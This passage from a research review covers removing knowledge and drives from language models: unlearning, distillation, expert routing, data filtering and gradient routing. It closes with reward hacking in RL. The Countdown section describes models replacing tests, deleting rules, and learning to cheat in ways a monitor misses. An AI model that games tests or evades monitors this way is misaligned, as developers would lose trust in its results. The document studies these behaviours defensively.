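The test also needs changes before it can be applied to a drive. Deeb and Roger say it does not cover capabilities such as coding, because these are hard to split into independent pieces. Drives are even harder to split, because training on bad medical advice produces bad financial advice even in a model that never had the drive. Recovery on V therefore suggests that the drive survived only if the behaviour returns faster than the same training produces it in such a model.

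### Two models with the same outputs

Existing methods may fail only because they imitate forgetting badly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this by giving a model an ideal example to imitate. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical "oracle" on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained. For comparison, they also trained a randomly initialised network to match the same probabilities.

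A test of outputs could hardly have distinguished the three models. The team then trained each of them on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the network that had started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The team found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. Even perfect imitation of a model that never learned an ability is therefore not enough to remove that ability.

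The random network suggests unlearning first and then distilling, which means training a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs no longer show the unwanted skill, so the new network mostly fails to learn it. Distilling made all three unlearning methods (gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU) much more resistant to relearning, in some cases almost as resistant as training on filtered data. It worked least well after RMU in arithmetic, where the unlearned model was a poor one to copy. It had 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% after MaxEnt.

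Training a fresh network is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights θ and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that draws a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. More damage made relearning slower and repair more costly. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

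The results were weaker on a real model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but testing it would require a longer run.

Distillation doesn't show whether Korean was contained in the original network. It doesn't identify the weights that held the Korean, and it would work just as well if Korean were spread through every layer, because the developer replaces much or all of the network rather than deleting a part.

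### Forgetting by rerouting

In mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, training can also lower the forget score by routing tokens away from the experts that hold the knowledge. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four standard unlearning methods to two MoE models and found that general accuracy often collapsed. In each layer, six to nine of the 64 experts handled most of the tokens in the forget set. As unlearning went on, the routers sent those tokens to other experts. Training then damaged experts that had little to do with the subject and left those that held the knowledge uncorrected, because they no longer received the tokens. Freezing the routers did not stop this, because each router's input comes from a residual stream that earlier layers can still change.

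The team's remedy, also called SEUF, picks the one expert with the highest average routing weight on the forget set. It trains only that expert and its router, with a penalty that keeps the expert active:

L(anchor) = ‖g − a‖²

where g lists the router's weights for all the experts in the layer, and a is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. When the team used RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, adding SEUF raised MMLU accuracy from 35.6% to 53.5%, compared with 59.8% before unlearning. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was about the same either way.

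Zhu and colleagues argue that a penalty only discourages rerouting, and that knowledge also survives in the experts that SEUF leaves alone. Their method, GRIP, puts a firm limit on how the routers may change. They measure the result by routing stability, which compares the set of experts S that a token used before unlearning with the set S′ that it uses afterwards:

RS = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|, averaged over tokens and layers

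If a token uses eight experts before unlearning and eight after, and six are the same, the two sets contain ten different experts in total, so the stability is 6/10, or 0.6. Ordinary unlearning lowered stability to as little as 0.21 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which corresponds to keeping just under three of the eight experts. GRIP kept it at 0.94 or above.

GRIP treats each expert's row of router weights separately. It removes any part of an update that would change the expert's score on retained text that used the expert. On retained text that did not use the expert, the score may rise, but not enough for the router to select it. For example, if the lowest-scoring selected expert scores 3.0 and an unselected one scores 2.2, the unselected expert's score may rise by a little less than 0.8. Another version uses less compute by running unlearning without these constraints and correcting the routers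 once at the end.

The table compares these versions with simpler constraints, using RMU on the cybersecurity questions. Low forget accuracy and high retain accuracy are better.

| Constraint on the routers | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Router weights frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
| All scores on retained text fixed | 38% | 68% | 0.96 |
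| GRIP during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| GRIP correction afterwards | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

Zhu and colleagues calculate routing stability on retained text, so it measures side effects more than erasure and doesn't show which experts handle the hazardous questions. To test erasure directly, they force those questions back through the experts that originally handled them. This raised accuracy from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning, from 25% to 33% after SEUF, and from 24% to 27% after GRIP. The methods ranked similarly when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt or rephrased the questions as poems.

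None of these attacks retrains the model. The dense model in Deeb and Roger's experiments had no router, yet it kept most of the facts it had supposedly forgotten. Unlearning can still suppress knowledge without removing it when the routing shortcut is closed, so GRIP needs a relearning test before anyone can treat its low scores as evidence of removal.

*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different cause of side effects. An expert learns from a token only when the token passes through it. If an expert processes 40% of the forget tokens but only 4% of the retain tokens, and the average gradients are equally large, the pressure to forget is ten times as strong as the pressure to preserve. Multiplying the whole retain loss by ten would balance this expert, but it would also hinder forgetting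 in experts that the retain tokens already protect.

The TRACE method selects every expert with unusually high activity on the forget set, freezes the rest of the network, and gives extra weight to retained tokens that pass through the selected experts. After unlearning, MMLU accuracy was 58% on Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 53% for the best rival method, and 55% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 51%. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was close to chance in all cases. Like SEUF's figures, these measure how much general accuracy a model loses when it is made to stop answering the targeted questions. The inference-time method reached a similar score without erasing anything.

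### Does it help to know the location?

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where a standard tracing method located a fact did not predict the best layer to edit. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that edits lasted better when they targeted the mechanism that looks a fact up. These earlier findings can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Editing any of many layers may change an answer, because they all write to the same stream, but an edit that leaves the stored fact intact is easier to reverse.

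SEUF provides a useful check because Zhuang and colleagues also applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert. The table gives accuracy on material the model was meant to forget, from WMDP and from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | Before unlearning | Highest-scoring expert | Random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | 41.9% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% |
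| Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU | 42.4% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RWKU | 53.8% | 1.3% | 11.8% |

Choosing the expert by its routing weight helped in three cases out of four. More surprisingly, training only the random expert removed at least 40% of the accuracy above the 25% guessing level on WMDP in all four cases, even though that expert is unlikely to have held most of the forgotten knowledge. RMU could have this effect because any expert that processes the tokens can write noise into the residual stream, and the noise can drown out knowledge stored elsewhere. So even when training a single part makes a behaviour disappear, the behaviour need not have been in that part.

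Side effects depend more clearly on which experts are updated. In another SEUF experiment, Zhuang and colleagues trained different experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite to about the same level of forgetting. General accuracy was 54.9% after training the top-ranked expert and 23.6% after training the one ranked 26th. TRACE's advantage also comes mostly from restricting updates to the selected experts. This restriction raised MMLU accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE from 23% to 57%, and reweighting the retained text added only about one more point.

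These comparisons provide little evidence about whether a well-placed edit lasts. For drives, the best evidence that such an edit might last comes from Orgad and colleagues, who deleted a tiny set of weights from their models and then trained them on bad advice. The models remained less prone to emergent misalignment. But the most robust unlearning of knowledge came from Lee and colleagues' distillation, which doesn't use information about where the knowledge is stored.

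### Repairing a drive with good examples

Developers usually try to remove a drive by training the model on good behaviour, and rarely use RMU or MaxEnt. This training works very well by the usual tests. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in an emergently misaligned model by training it on a few hundred benign examples.

The good examples need not match the harmful ones. When Askin and colleagues used good answers to repair the harm, answers from most combinations of subject and task worked, whichever task had caused it. They measured this on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. A developer who finds a drive may therefore be able to suppress it without knowing what caused it.

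The team also repaired models by distillation from an aligned teacher. In one version, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every next token in a text. In another, the student writes its own text and the teacher only scores the tokens. Both brought misalignment back down to about its original level. Repair worked even when it used the harmful text that had caused the misalignment, because the student learns from the aligned teacher's probabilities for that text rather than from the text itself.

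In a relearning test, a skill that returns after a little training was never gone. By the same reasoning, if a few hundred examples restore good behaviour after thousands of harmful ones, the harmful training probably suppressed the good disposition without erasing it. Askin and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that aligned teachers repaired students almost fully, while misaligned teachers corrupted them only partly. The models had already received extensive safety training. But a few hundred good examples can presumably also suppress a harmful disposition without erasing it.

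Dubiński and colleagues found a small remnant of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a Python template, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none from the original model under the same prompt. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), and they came mainly from two of the questions. The repair removed most of the visible drive even in this code-like context, but 10,000 examples did not quite eliminate it there, while a few hundred seem to be enough on the standard questions.

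A difference in the training data can also make a repaired model appear to resist relearning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the repaired model at first stayed aligned through a second round of training on risky financial advice, as if the repair had made it immune. That resistance disappeared once the team matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers.

Renewed misalignment shows that the drive survived only if it appears faster than it did in the original model. Suppose the original model needs 400 bad examples before 20% of its answers are misaligned. If the repaired model needs only 100, the repair hid a drive that was still largely in place. If it needs 390, the drive is gone as far as this test can detect. The bad examples should come from a subject that neither earlier phase used, with answers of matched length, and the test questions should include some that resemble the original harmful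 data.

If a repaired model failed that test, a developer could try Lee and colleagues' remedy and distil it into a fresh network. This is less certain to work for a drive than for Korean, because Askin and colleagues found that misaligned teachers can pass on their misalignment through harmless text. When such teachers taught Llama 3.1 8B using only mathematics problems, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to between 25% and 32%, depending on the training method. Those teachers were openly misaligned, and the student had started from the same weights as its teacher. A repaired teacher would send a weaker signal, and a student with random weights might not learn from it. UNDO's student keeps part of its teacher's weights, so it may be more likely to inherit the drive. Testing this would require distilling a repaired model into both kinds of student and giving each the relearning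 test.

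## Can training place unwanted knowledge in a part that can be removed?

Unlearning starts after a network has spread what it learned across its weights. A developer can instead restrict learning from unwanted text to chosen weights during training, then delete those weights. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this removes the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering the text out before training. It works better than filtering when much of the unwanted text is unlabeled. Most of the evidence is about how well models predict text, and the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones.

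### Leaving the data out

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to keep it out of the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

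Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve neighbouring knowledge of biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of its training compute to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. With document filtering, it needed about 1/30. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

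A filtered model is therefore the usual benchmark for removal, but filtering has two drawbacks. Each training run produces one model, so a developer has to train twice to get a version with virology for vetted laboratories and a version without it for everyone else. Filtering also depends on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it discards more than 8% of the training data.

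### A separate expert for each kind of data

*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes an early alternative to separate training runs. Each layer has a separate expert for each domain of text, and a label for the text's source determines which expert processes it. A developer can add an expert for a new domain or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) separates the data even more strictly. Each data owner trains an expert independently on a private dataset, and a domain-aware router then combines the experts without joint training. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved results by a relative 41% on average. Users can leave out an expert, along with the data it was trained on, without retraining.

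The drawback of strict separation is that the experts cannot learn from one another's data. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories, treating four of 48 topics as unwanted. DEMix has no large MLP shared across all the text, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own stories. On the other 44 topics, the model did only as well as an ordinary model does a quarter of the way through training.

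Missing labels cause a second problem. If nobody has labelled a virology article, DEMix sends it to the general expert, which learns virology from it. Deleting the virology expert doesn't remove what the general expert learned.

### Choosing which weights an example may change

Gradient routing lets the whole network help to predict every text but restricts which parts learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, training on an example z changes a parameter θⱼ by

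Δθⱼ = −η αⱼ(z) ∂L(z)/∂θⱼ

where L is the loss, η is the step size, and αⱼ(z) is a number that the developer chooses. Setting αⱼ(z) to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 leaves the parameter unchanged. For a virology article, a developer might choose 1 for the weights of a virology module and 0 for all others. The module doesn't have to learn English again, because the rest of the network still supplies it.

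An experiment with images of handwritten digits shows that separation needs this kind of control. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress each image into 32 numbers and rebuild the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty for using more numbers than needed. A decoder given only the last 16 numbers could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. When a network was trained on only one group of digits, a decoder could still rebuild the other group from the numbers the network produced.

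To remove knowledge from a language model, the team used three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised neurons to certain layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the unwanted texts, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

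The team first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did, and the removal held up better after retraining on 64 unwanted stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the wanted stories. When every story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best. After the team allowed for the general damage, routing did only about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

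A larger test, on a 700-million-parameter model, had the same weakness. The team routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so before any further training, the deletion hurt general ability more than biology. The team then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps and on two biology examples for 20 steps. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The gap hardly changed when the team excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had become worse at predicting other words in the biology text too.

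### Training the rest of the network to do without the module

Shilov and colleagues reduced this damage with a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations, which also stops the error signal from reaching earlier layers through those activations. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual, then discards the updates to parameters that should not learn from the example. It also switches off the module while the model trains on some of the wanted text, so that the remaining weights learn to work without it.

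A developer sorts the data into three groups. With biology as the unwanted subject, they work as follows.

| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology module only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the biology module | All except the biology module |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first experiment used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In each layer of a model with 64 million parameters, the module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model at any given level of English performance. At the end of training, its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, and about as good as the filtered model's had been four-fifths of the way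 through.

The second experiment was more realistic because the labels contained natural errors. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to identify the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Many articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, so the team compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

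The first three numeric columns below show lost performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could predict the text equally well with 38% less training compute. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps, each with 260,000 biology tokens, that the model needed to match an ordinary model on biology.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects | Relearning steps |
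|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | – | 50 |

The filters' penalties on general subjects are negative because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, so more of those steps used general text. SGTM's penalty on general subjects was 5 to 6% of the compute, and it was much higher on subjects close to biology.

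Relearning took seven times as long after SGTM as after RMU. This is good evidence of removal, but a generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly. To check this, the team tested relearning in filtered models stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. The SGTM model needed about as many steps to relearn as the model trained with the weak filter, but SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

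The Wikipedia model trained with SGTM also learned surprisingly little biology, with an 85% compute penalty on the subject even when the module was switched on. A developer could delete the module to make a safe model, but would not have a good biology model to offer trusted users. Loosening the restrictions and enlarging the module cut the penalty to 30%, and deleting the module then raised it to 88%. This version comes closer to placing knowledge in a removable part, whereas the original mostly prevented the model from acquiring it.

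### How much knowledge escapes the module?

Unlabelled text can update every weight, so some unwanted knowledge will end up outside the module. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage as the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would have to train on to match their model after they deleted its Spanish module.

They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This gave a curve for converting any loss into a number of Spanish tokens. In one SGTM run, 20% of the Spanish text had no label, which came to 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

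965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067, or about 0.7%

A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have 100% leakage by definition, because the model would learn from all of them as usual.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in the smaller models, which went down to 8 million parameters. This trend is encouraging because larger models might instead have learned more from the few examples that a classifier misses. But these models are too small to show what would happen in a model thousands of times larger.

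The figure may also be somewhat too low. After a deletion, a model can give the affected words unrealistically low probabilities, which overstates how much knowledge the deletion removed. The team corrected for this in its main experiments by adjusting the output scores, but not in the leakage measurement. It would help to repeat the measurement with that correction, and again after a little fine-tuning on Spanish.

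### Why would unlabelled text update the right module?

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as an explanation. Training on labelled examples first creates useful features in the module. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

Suppose the score for a Spanish word needs to reach 10, and let the score be

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

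where the first term comes from the module and the second from the rest of the network. The activations a₁ and a₂ are fixed, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. For a squared error, each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its activation, so each term grows in proportion to a².

Suppose labelled stories have already raised the module's term to 9, and its neurons respond three times as strongly to Spanish as the others do. An unlabelled story then leaves an error of 1. The module learns 0.9 of this and the rest of the network learns 0.1, because each part's share is proportional to the square of its response (3² = 9 and 1² = 1). If the module had been left out of the prediction, as in DEMix, the error would have been 10 and the rest of the network would have learned all of it.

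DEMix failed in this way in Cloud and colleagues' forest-story experiment, where deleting its expert for unwanted stories was useless unless every such story had a label. In another experiment, absorption reached beyond the routed examples. The team routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, but after training that entry was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

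Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They removed all the masks from a Spanish SGTM model and measured the size of each story's gradient relative to that of the weights it would update. Spanish stories mainly updated the Spanish module, and English stories mainly updated the other weights. The module also received much stronger updates from Spanish stories than from English ones.

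The other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The model had trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows what happens once a module has specialised, but not whether it would specialise the same way if many labels were missing.

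A concurrent method suggests that masking gradients may not be necessary. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 neurons were active for every article. Each article also had its own 100 neurons, called its sinks, chosen at random from a pool of 8,000.

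Both groups of neurons could learn from every article. The team argues that facts found in only one article end up in its sinks because training on other articles rarely changes those neurons, whereas every article changes the shared ones. Once the sinks predict the fact, little error remains to teach it to the shared neurons. Switching from an article's sinks to those of the most similar article removed most facts unique to the first article, and the results closely matched those of retraining without it. The model kept facts that appeared in several articles.

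This is closely related to absorption. An important limit is that switching off one source's sinks cannot remove anything that many sources reinforce, because that goes into the shared neurons.

### A core and one module per subject

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once with GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each MLP layer has a large core and a small module for each subject. The layer computes

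h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Unlike an MoE model, GRAM has no learned router, and the label on the training text decides which module is on.

Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module, and in the main experiments it also updated the rest of the network half the time. When the model trained on general text, a randomly chosen module was turned on for 20% of batches so that the core and modules would learn to work together without harming general predictions.

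The team scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 means the model matches an ordinary model that is 60% of the way through training. The table gives scores on the children's stories for models with about 26 million parameters. "After relearning" means after fine-tuning on 128 stories from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | After relearning |
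|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A score of 0.77 on removed topics is consistent with successful removal, since the filtered models scored 0.78 without training on those topics. Predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English. The missing knowledge is easier to see in the models' writing. Given the opening of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

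The LoRA models are a useful comparison because their base network saw only general stories, so deleting a topic's adapter leaves no trace of that topic. MaxEnt, which makes an already trained model's predictions uninformative, left most of the knowledge recoverable.

Letting unwanted text update the core involved a trade-off, because it raised scores on both kept and removed topics. Kept topics scored 0.88 when unwanted text could never update the core and 1.04 when it always could, while removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. Some separation remained even when every example could update the core, as absorption would predict.

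For a more realistic test, the team trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four specialist subjects, such as virology. GRAM and the adapters both came close to filtering's results on general text and on kept and removed subjects, and resisted relearning about as well. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five.

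The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge that a model trained on filtered data can't get elsewhere.

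The researchers ran only one experiment per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM also did better than expected on virology with the module on. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients across batches, which made the modules learn more, so scale is probably not the cause.

### Missing labels and combinations of modules

GRAM and the LoRA adapters performed similarly when every text had a label. The team also trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM switched on the core and all four modules for unlabelled text and trained them all on it.

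With every module deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the unwanted subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. It scored 0.96 on general text, slightly below their 0.99. GRAM was trained on the same unlabelled virology as the other models, but deleting its modules removed much more of what it had learned. To get good results, the team had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%, so a developer may need to adjust the design to the quality of the labels.

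GRAM also made it easier to combine subjects. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with only the virology module on, though it had never trained with all four on at once, whereas adding several LoRA adapters together made predictions worse in every subject. Because each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

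The difference comes from the training method, not the shape of the modules. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and replaced the ordinary adapters with small MLPs, and neither change affected the results much. One likely reason the training method matters is that GRAM's modules are sometimes on during general training and learn not to interfere. When the team left out that step in the story experiments, switching on a module lowered the general score from 0.98 to 0.87. They say they have no clear account of why GRAM's modules combine better.

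### Could better filtering do the same job?

The strongest practical argument against routing is that a developer could improve the filter instead. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if it removes text more readily and the developer spends more compute on training. They also found that classifiers for single tokens could learn from weak labels, but classifiers for whole documents could not. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that removed whole articles, and Roland and colleagues labelled text by dataset, so neither study shows that routing would beat a good token-level filter.

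Random gaps in the labels are also an easy case for absorption. The unlabelled virology papers in GRAM's experiment were like the labelled ones, so the module had already learned features that applied to them. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous advice in informal language. The California and virology-token experiments suggest that absorption can also work on unlabelled examples that differ somewhat from the labelled ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests monitors with systematic blind spots.

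Routing still lets one training run serve several groups of users, which filtering can't do even with better labels. For a developer who needs only one version, routing may not be worth a 5% compute penalty and a more complicated training process. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as preliminary research that the company has not used in any production model and may never use.

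### What the tests leave out

Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and no choice of labels or modules will help when the harmful task needs the same knowledge as the useful one. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another, but argue that routing could reduce that harm. The Wikipedia experiment gives some support to this. SGTM lost more biology than the strict filter and kept more medicine and chemistry, but it still had a 38% penalty on related subjects.

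The SGTM and GRAM results are also limited because they measure prediction loss, which does not directly show what a person could do with the model. Shilov and colleagues checked that the extra loss was spread across many biology tokens and did not come from a few extreme failures, but their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities. Routed models need the kind of testing that Rathi and Radford did on models trained on filtered data, which scored around chance on two medical exams and gave a tenth as many correct answers to health questions.

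A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge or read it in the prompt, as a reader commented on the post in which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues introduced GRAM. One reply was that an attacker would still have to supply a large amount of virology, which uses compute and gives the developer something to monitor. That reply is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but much weaker for one whose weights are public, because nobody can monitor its prompts.

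Later training could also weaken the separation, and the routing experiments do not test this. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model doesn't need to know a subject well to learn to decline questions about it. In GRAM, however, instruction tuning with a module switched on could teach the core to rely on that module or copy some of its knowledge into the core. Repeating the deletion and relearning tests after instruction tuning would show whether either happens.

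## Can the same method contain a drive and not only knowledge?

A developer can route virology into a module because a classifier can recognise a virology article. A drive has no subject matter, so the labels have to describe what the model did, and tools that judge behaviour tend to miss the same kinds of case repeatedly. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient routing on reward hacking using labels with such gaps. In most of the experiments, deleting the module removed nearly all the cheating, including cheating that the labels had missed. The models sometimes lost useful skills too, and the paper did not test how quickly the cheating would return with further training.

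### Routing the cheating instead of punishing it

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a monitor (a program or second model that checks for cheating) and take reward away from the answers it flags. Cheating that the monitor misses then earns more reward than cheating it catches, so the model learns to cheat undetected.

The team's method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), uses the monitor only to choose which weights learn from each answer. The original model stays frozen. Every MLP gets two sets of new neurons, a retain adapter R and a forget adapter F, whose outputs add to its own:

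MLP(x) + R(x) + F(x)

| Answer | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged as cheating | Both | Forget adapter only, at double strength |
| From the anchor environment | Retain adapter only | Retain adapter only |

The gradients for the two adapters are therefore

g_R = (1/N) ∇_R [L(unflagged) + 0 · L(flagged) + L(anchor)]

g_F = (1/N) ∇_F [L(unflagged) + 2 · L(flagged)]

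where each L is the total loss over answers of that kind and N is the number of answers. The factor of 2 makes up for the retain adapter not learning. Without it, training would reinforce flagged cheating more weakly than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would in effect be part of the reward again.

The anchor environment is a separate task, similar to the main one but with no opportunity to cheat. It trains the retain adapter without the forget adapter, which is how the model will run once the developer deletes the forget adapter.

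GRAFT also changes how training scores an answer. The usual algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a prompt four times. Two flagged cheats and one honest success earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest answers score +0.25 and −0.75. Only these two answers update the retain adapter, so training would, on balance, push it away from answering honestly. GRAFT instead compares every answer with the average for the unflagged answers, which is 0.5 here, so the honest answers score +0.5 and −0.5.

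### Three ways to cheat at arithmetic

The main experiment used a number game called Countdown. The model gets a few numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and has to combine all of them to reach a target, such as 98. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes the test. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor flagged every replaced test and no other cheating.

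Ward and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that cheated in 4.7% of its answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it replaced the test in most answers. When the team penalised answers that a monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test, but in about 26% of answers it deleted the rule about reusing numbers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the reward and the monitor's flags would have preferred this model to every other model except GRAFT's.

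With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were on. After the team deleted the forget adapter, the model cheated in 1.6%. It also solved more problems than the original model in a version of the game that made cheating impossible. The paper's main text puts the gain at about 16 percentage points, but a table in the appendix implies 19.

Deletion alone does not explain this. When the team trained the same two adapters without routing and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers. Training only in the anchor environment, a set of programming problems, did not teach the model to cheat, but it barely improved the model at Countdown.

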